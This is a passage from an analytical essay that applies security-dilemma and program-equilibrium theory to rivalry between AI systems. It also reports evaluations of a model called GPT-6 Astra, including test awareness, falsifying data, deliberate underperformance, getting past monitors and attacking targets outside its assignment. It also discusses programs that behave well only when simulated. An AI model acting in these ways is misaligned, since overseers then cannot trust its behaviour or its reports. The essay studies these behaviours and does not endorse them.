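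Scholars disagree about how often states can find a step that credibly shows peaceful intentions. Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the opposing view, that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to send. They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and report strong support. Such experiments can show that people understand these signals when an experimenter sets the payoffs, but governments have to guess each other's payoffs and may disagree about how much a gesture gave up.

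### Gorbachev's troop cuts

In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw the forces that NATO most feared in a surprise attack, including six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, assault troops, and equipment for crossing rivers. In Kydd's account, words had not persuaded American leaders that Gorbachev wanted cooperation. They concluded that he did after he took steps that an expansionist would have avoided, such as these cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

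The size of a military cut matters less than which capabilities it gives up. Nikita Khrushchev announced cuts of more than 1.8 million troops in 1955 and 1956, but John Foster Dulles was not reassured. The Soviet Union was acquiring nuclear weapons and needed fewer soldiers, so an expansionist government could have made the same cuts. A sceptic could object to the 1988 cuts on similar grounds, because the Soviet economy was failing and even an expansionist government might have wanted a cheaper army. The choice of forces partly answers this objection, since a government that only wanted to save money would have had no special reason to start with the tanks nearest to West Germany.

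Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can seldom reveal peaceful motives safely, because they can do so only if offensive and defensive forces look different and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If attack has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive forces may not survive. If defence has it, every state buys defensive forces whatever its motives, and a small concession proves little because it leaves the state almost as safe as before. His cases include the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev and Gorbachev.

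Jervis's safest world, in which defence is stronger than attack and can be told apart from it, is therefore a poor one for learning what a rival wants. This matters less there, because a state that is easy to defend has less need to know. The problem is more serious when attack has the advantage, because that is when a state most needs to know its rival's motives and when revealing its own is most dangerous.

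Most AI buildups fail Montgomery's first condition. Hardened security comes closer to meeting it, but an expansionist system would want that too. A system could send a more promising signal by publishing the software flaws it finds, because an expansionist would lose potential weapons once others repaired those flaws, while a security seeker would lose little.

Nobody can see which flaws a system has kept back, but an observer could partly check by searching the same software and keeping its own list. If the rival publishes most of the flaws on that list but never the most useful ones, it is probably hoarding them. But the rival may have missed those flaws because it searches differently, and an observer that keeps a secret list of flaws is itself behaving like an expansionist.

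### Why inspection can weaken the inspected

A system could allow inspection instead of making a peaceful gesture. If the other side could see that the system wasn't arming, it wouldn't have to judge the system's character. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating doesn't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state could always let inspectors in. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, they argue, a deal would always be possible, even if the state was strongly tempted to cheat.

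In practice, inspectors who visit a base to check that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack using what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose that inspectors must be able to catch 60 per cent of violations to deter cheating, but that access that let them catch more than 40 per cent would make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides.

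Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly by presumption, that the programmes continued. Iraq had hidden so much before that a lack of evidence didn't surprise them. They treated the obstruction as a sign of guilt, though fear of an overthrow would explain it at least as well. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

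Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit than warships because they are not large physical objects that look different from civilian ones. Inspecting a weapon also risks revealing more if it is kept near other secrets.

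Outsiders can observe the size of a data centre, as they can a warship. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong forum essay about rivalry between states, points out that they can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can't easily learn which algorithms it runs. To find out, an inspector would need access to the software and perhaps to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Unlike someone who counts a warship's guns, an inspector who has read all of the weights can make a copy of the model, which the rival could then run or search for weaknesses.

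### Programs that read each other

Software has an option that governments don't, because a computer can either run a program or compare it with other programs as a file. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from this fact and uses the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two programmers who must each decide whether to share disk space.

Two programmers each submit a program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and each program can read the other. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the first programmer can then get at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once.

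Programs that read each other's code can cooperate even if they act for expansionists rather than security seekers, because the players in this model have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Neither program needs to establish the other's motives, since it can read in the code what the other will do. Tennenholtz also proves more generally that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Mutual defection is one of these outcomes, so code-reading makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

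The method's main weakness is that it accepts only exact copies, so a program with one extra space would count as an enemy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these arrangements "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They instead study programs that run each other, so that two programs that act alike receive the same treatment.

A simple program of this type cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it. This chain ends when one simulated program cooperates outright, which takes about 20 steps on average. Every program above it copies that choice, so both sides cooperate. If a program always defects, this program cooperates with it only 5 per cent of the time. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, the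 defector scores 2.1 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

This approach would take a lot of computation for large models, because every step requires running the other system. It also assumes that a program behaves the same way inside a simulation as outside. A program that could tell the difference might cooperate whenever another system was simulating it and attack when the move was real.

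Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the approach to secrets in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In their framework, a program can reveal private information only if the other program has committed to using it acceptably. They prove that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach an outcome without a mediator that no alternative would beat for everyone. In 1904 Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without giving away its plan of attack. Two programs in that position could first commit to a settlement that depended on their true strengths, then disclose them. The same idea might ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a program could check for banned activity and pass on nothing else.

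It is unclear whether real systems could do any of this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that it may be impractical for systems to reveal their commitments or source code, and that different implementations of commitments may be incompatible. Rival developers would also have to agree on a common format before their systems could make a conditional promise.

### When capable systems would still fight

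These results suggest that sufficiently capable systems should rarely fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has examined when that would be wrong for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broadly human or greater abilities. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, it gives two possible reasons why AGIs might fail to avoid conflict by default. Either fighting doesn't harm the systems themselves, or systems capable of a harmful fight aren't capable of avoiding it.

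*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that every party would have preferred. The first reason applies when no such outcome exists, for instance if a system values its rival's destruction as an end in itself. Better communication would not help in that case, because full disclosure would only confirm the danger. Security seekers can't be in this position with each other, because both prefer peace to conflict.

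The second reason is the one that matters for the spiral model. Fearon's obstacles to a deal were private information and promises that nobody can enforce. Conditional disclosure and readable code are possible remedies, but systems may learn to attack before they acquire them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Verifying another system's commitments is a separate ability that depends on the other system's cooperation. If it comes later, there will be a dangerous period in which systems have reason to fear each other but cannot prove that their intentions are peaceful.

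### Copies and strangers

Even copies of one model may still need these steps, because a copy can't be sure of predicting another's move from what it would do in the same position. In Chupilkin's games, two copies given the same prompt made different final choices in 25 of the 80 baseline games. Such differences can arise because models usually generate text partly at random.

In the earlier game, a system should hold if its rival is at least 2/3 likely to hold, so a system facing a copy of itself doesn't need to be certain what the copy will do. It could run itself 100 times in the copy's position and count how often it held. If it held 80 times, it should hold in the game. To do this it would need the copy's instructions, memory and latest information, which a rival owner has strong reasons to keep secret. Two copies of a model are different programs in Tennenholtz's sense if one has orders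 to defend a network and the other has orders to break into it.

The count is also circular, because the other copy's decision depends on what it expects the first to do. Two copies that both expect an attack would predict each other correctly and fight. Some philosophers think a copy can escape this circle by treating its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. With the same payoffs, holding would then be better if the two copies choose the same action at least 60 per cent of the time. Others reply that a choice can't influence a separate system that has already chosen, so a copy that expects an attack should still strike first.

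Different models lack the shared starting point. One system can simulate another only if it has the other's weights, which most leading developers keep secret. Otherwise it has to guess from the other's past behaviour or from what it would do itself. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 mistakenly projected its own behaviour onto Claude when it expected Claude to keep to its signals. Open weights would make a system easier for others to run and test, but also easier to search for weaknesses, as Coe and Vaynman's argument implies.

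### What tests and written reasoning reveal

An inspector with access to a system could test how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat, but a hostile system can behave well whenever it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. At the high effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure rose to 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting.

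These rates limit how much a pass can show about a model's intentions. Suppose that a peaceful model passes every test, while a hostile one passes only the tests it recognises. If the hostile model recognises 27.7 per cent of them, a single pass multiplies the odds that a model is peaceful by 1/0.277, or about 3.6. At 50.6 per cent, a pass about doubles the odds, and at 100 per cent it leaves them unchanged. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make a pass even weaker evidence. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

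Other evidence from OpenAI is more encouraging. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious violations by Astra, compared with 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was about the same when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain all of it.

A system can also appear more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. A rival that saw only the attacks might conclude that Astra was expansionist.

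Inspectors have also relied on written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. Just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, but it can now do more without writing any reasoning.

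OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it pushed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra generally respects limits better than Sol. This is a reasonable defence of a product whose developer wants it to be honest, but it is less relevant to a security dilemma, where a rival system's owner might order it to hide its plans. OpenAI itself calls for ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely only on its written reasoning.

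### What happens after the inspection

Even a perfect reading of a system's intentions would apply only to the version the inspector saw. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer compares the programs and then runs those same programs. Two rival AI systems have no such computer, so one could show a peaceful program and run another.

A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would reveal any change to the file, but it can't prove that a machine is running that file. Special chips could report the fingerprint of whatever they run. The inspector would then have to trust those chips and be sure that the rival had no other chips, which requires counting hardware. Outsiders can do that better than they can tell what a person or a model intends.

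Changing a system's instructions can change how often it attacks, even if its weights stay the same. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. An inspector who approved the weights would have learned little about which behavior to expect.

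Gorbachev's withdrawal of six tank divisions from central Europe was different, because the Soviet Union could not have returned them overnight or in secret. A comparable step for an AI system would be physical and slow to reverse, such as dismantling part of a data centre. Observers would learn less from this than from reading the system's goals, but what they learned would remain true for longer.

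### Are AI intentions harder to read than those of states?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to argue that wars between people and AI systems would be especially hard to avoid. He concentrates on three causes of war. The two sides may disagree about who would win, AI systems may gain power too quickly for either side to trust a bargain to last, and there may be no shared limits, such as borders or the protection of civilians, to stop a war from escalating. The first cause matters most for reading a rival. Goldstein writes that AI capabilities are difficult to measure and that AI systems are "famously uninterpretable" because their plans emerge from training rather than from a designer's instructions. They can also behave unexpectedly in new situations, and there is no record of earlier wars between people and AI to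 learn from.

All three causes concern strength and bargaining more than motives. A report by The Debrief extends the difficulty of reading AI systems to their "intentions". This is partly reasonable, because if nobody can trace how a system arrives at its plans, it is hard to tell whether it builds up from fear or greed. But some of Goldstein's reasons depend on differences between people and machines, such as how they analyse evidence, and those differences may be smaller between two AI systems. Other reasons would still apply, since a model doesn't necessarily understand another model's weights any better than people do, and two new systems would have no shared history.

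The intentions of states are also hard to read, as the long dispute over Germany's aims in 1914 shows. An AI system is easier to study in one respect, because a tester with access can run it through the same situation 10,000 times, as Apollo did, while nobody could replay July 1914. Whether an AI system's intentions are harder to read than a state's therefore depends largely on access. A developer may know more about its own model than any government knows about a rival, but a rival system that sees only the model's public actions may know much less.

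AI systems that understand one another well might also find it easier to coordinate against humanity, so Goldstein suggests building them with many different designs. Those differences would also make it harder for the systems to predict or verify one another, and so to avoid a spiral. Copies that can read each other's code might avoid conflict with each other but still be dangerous to everyone else.
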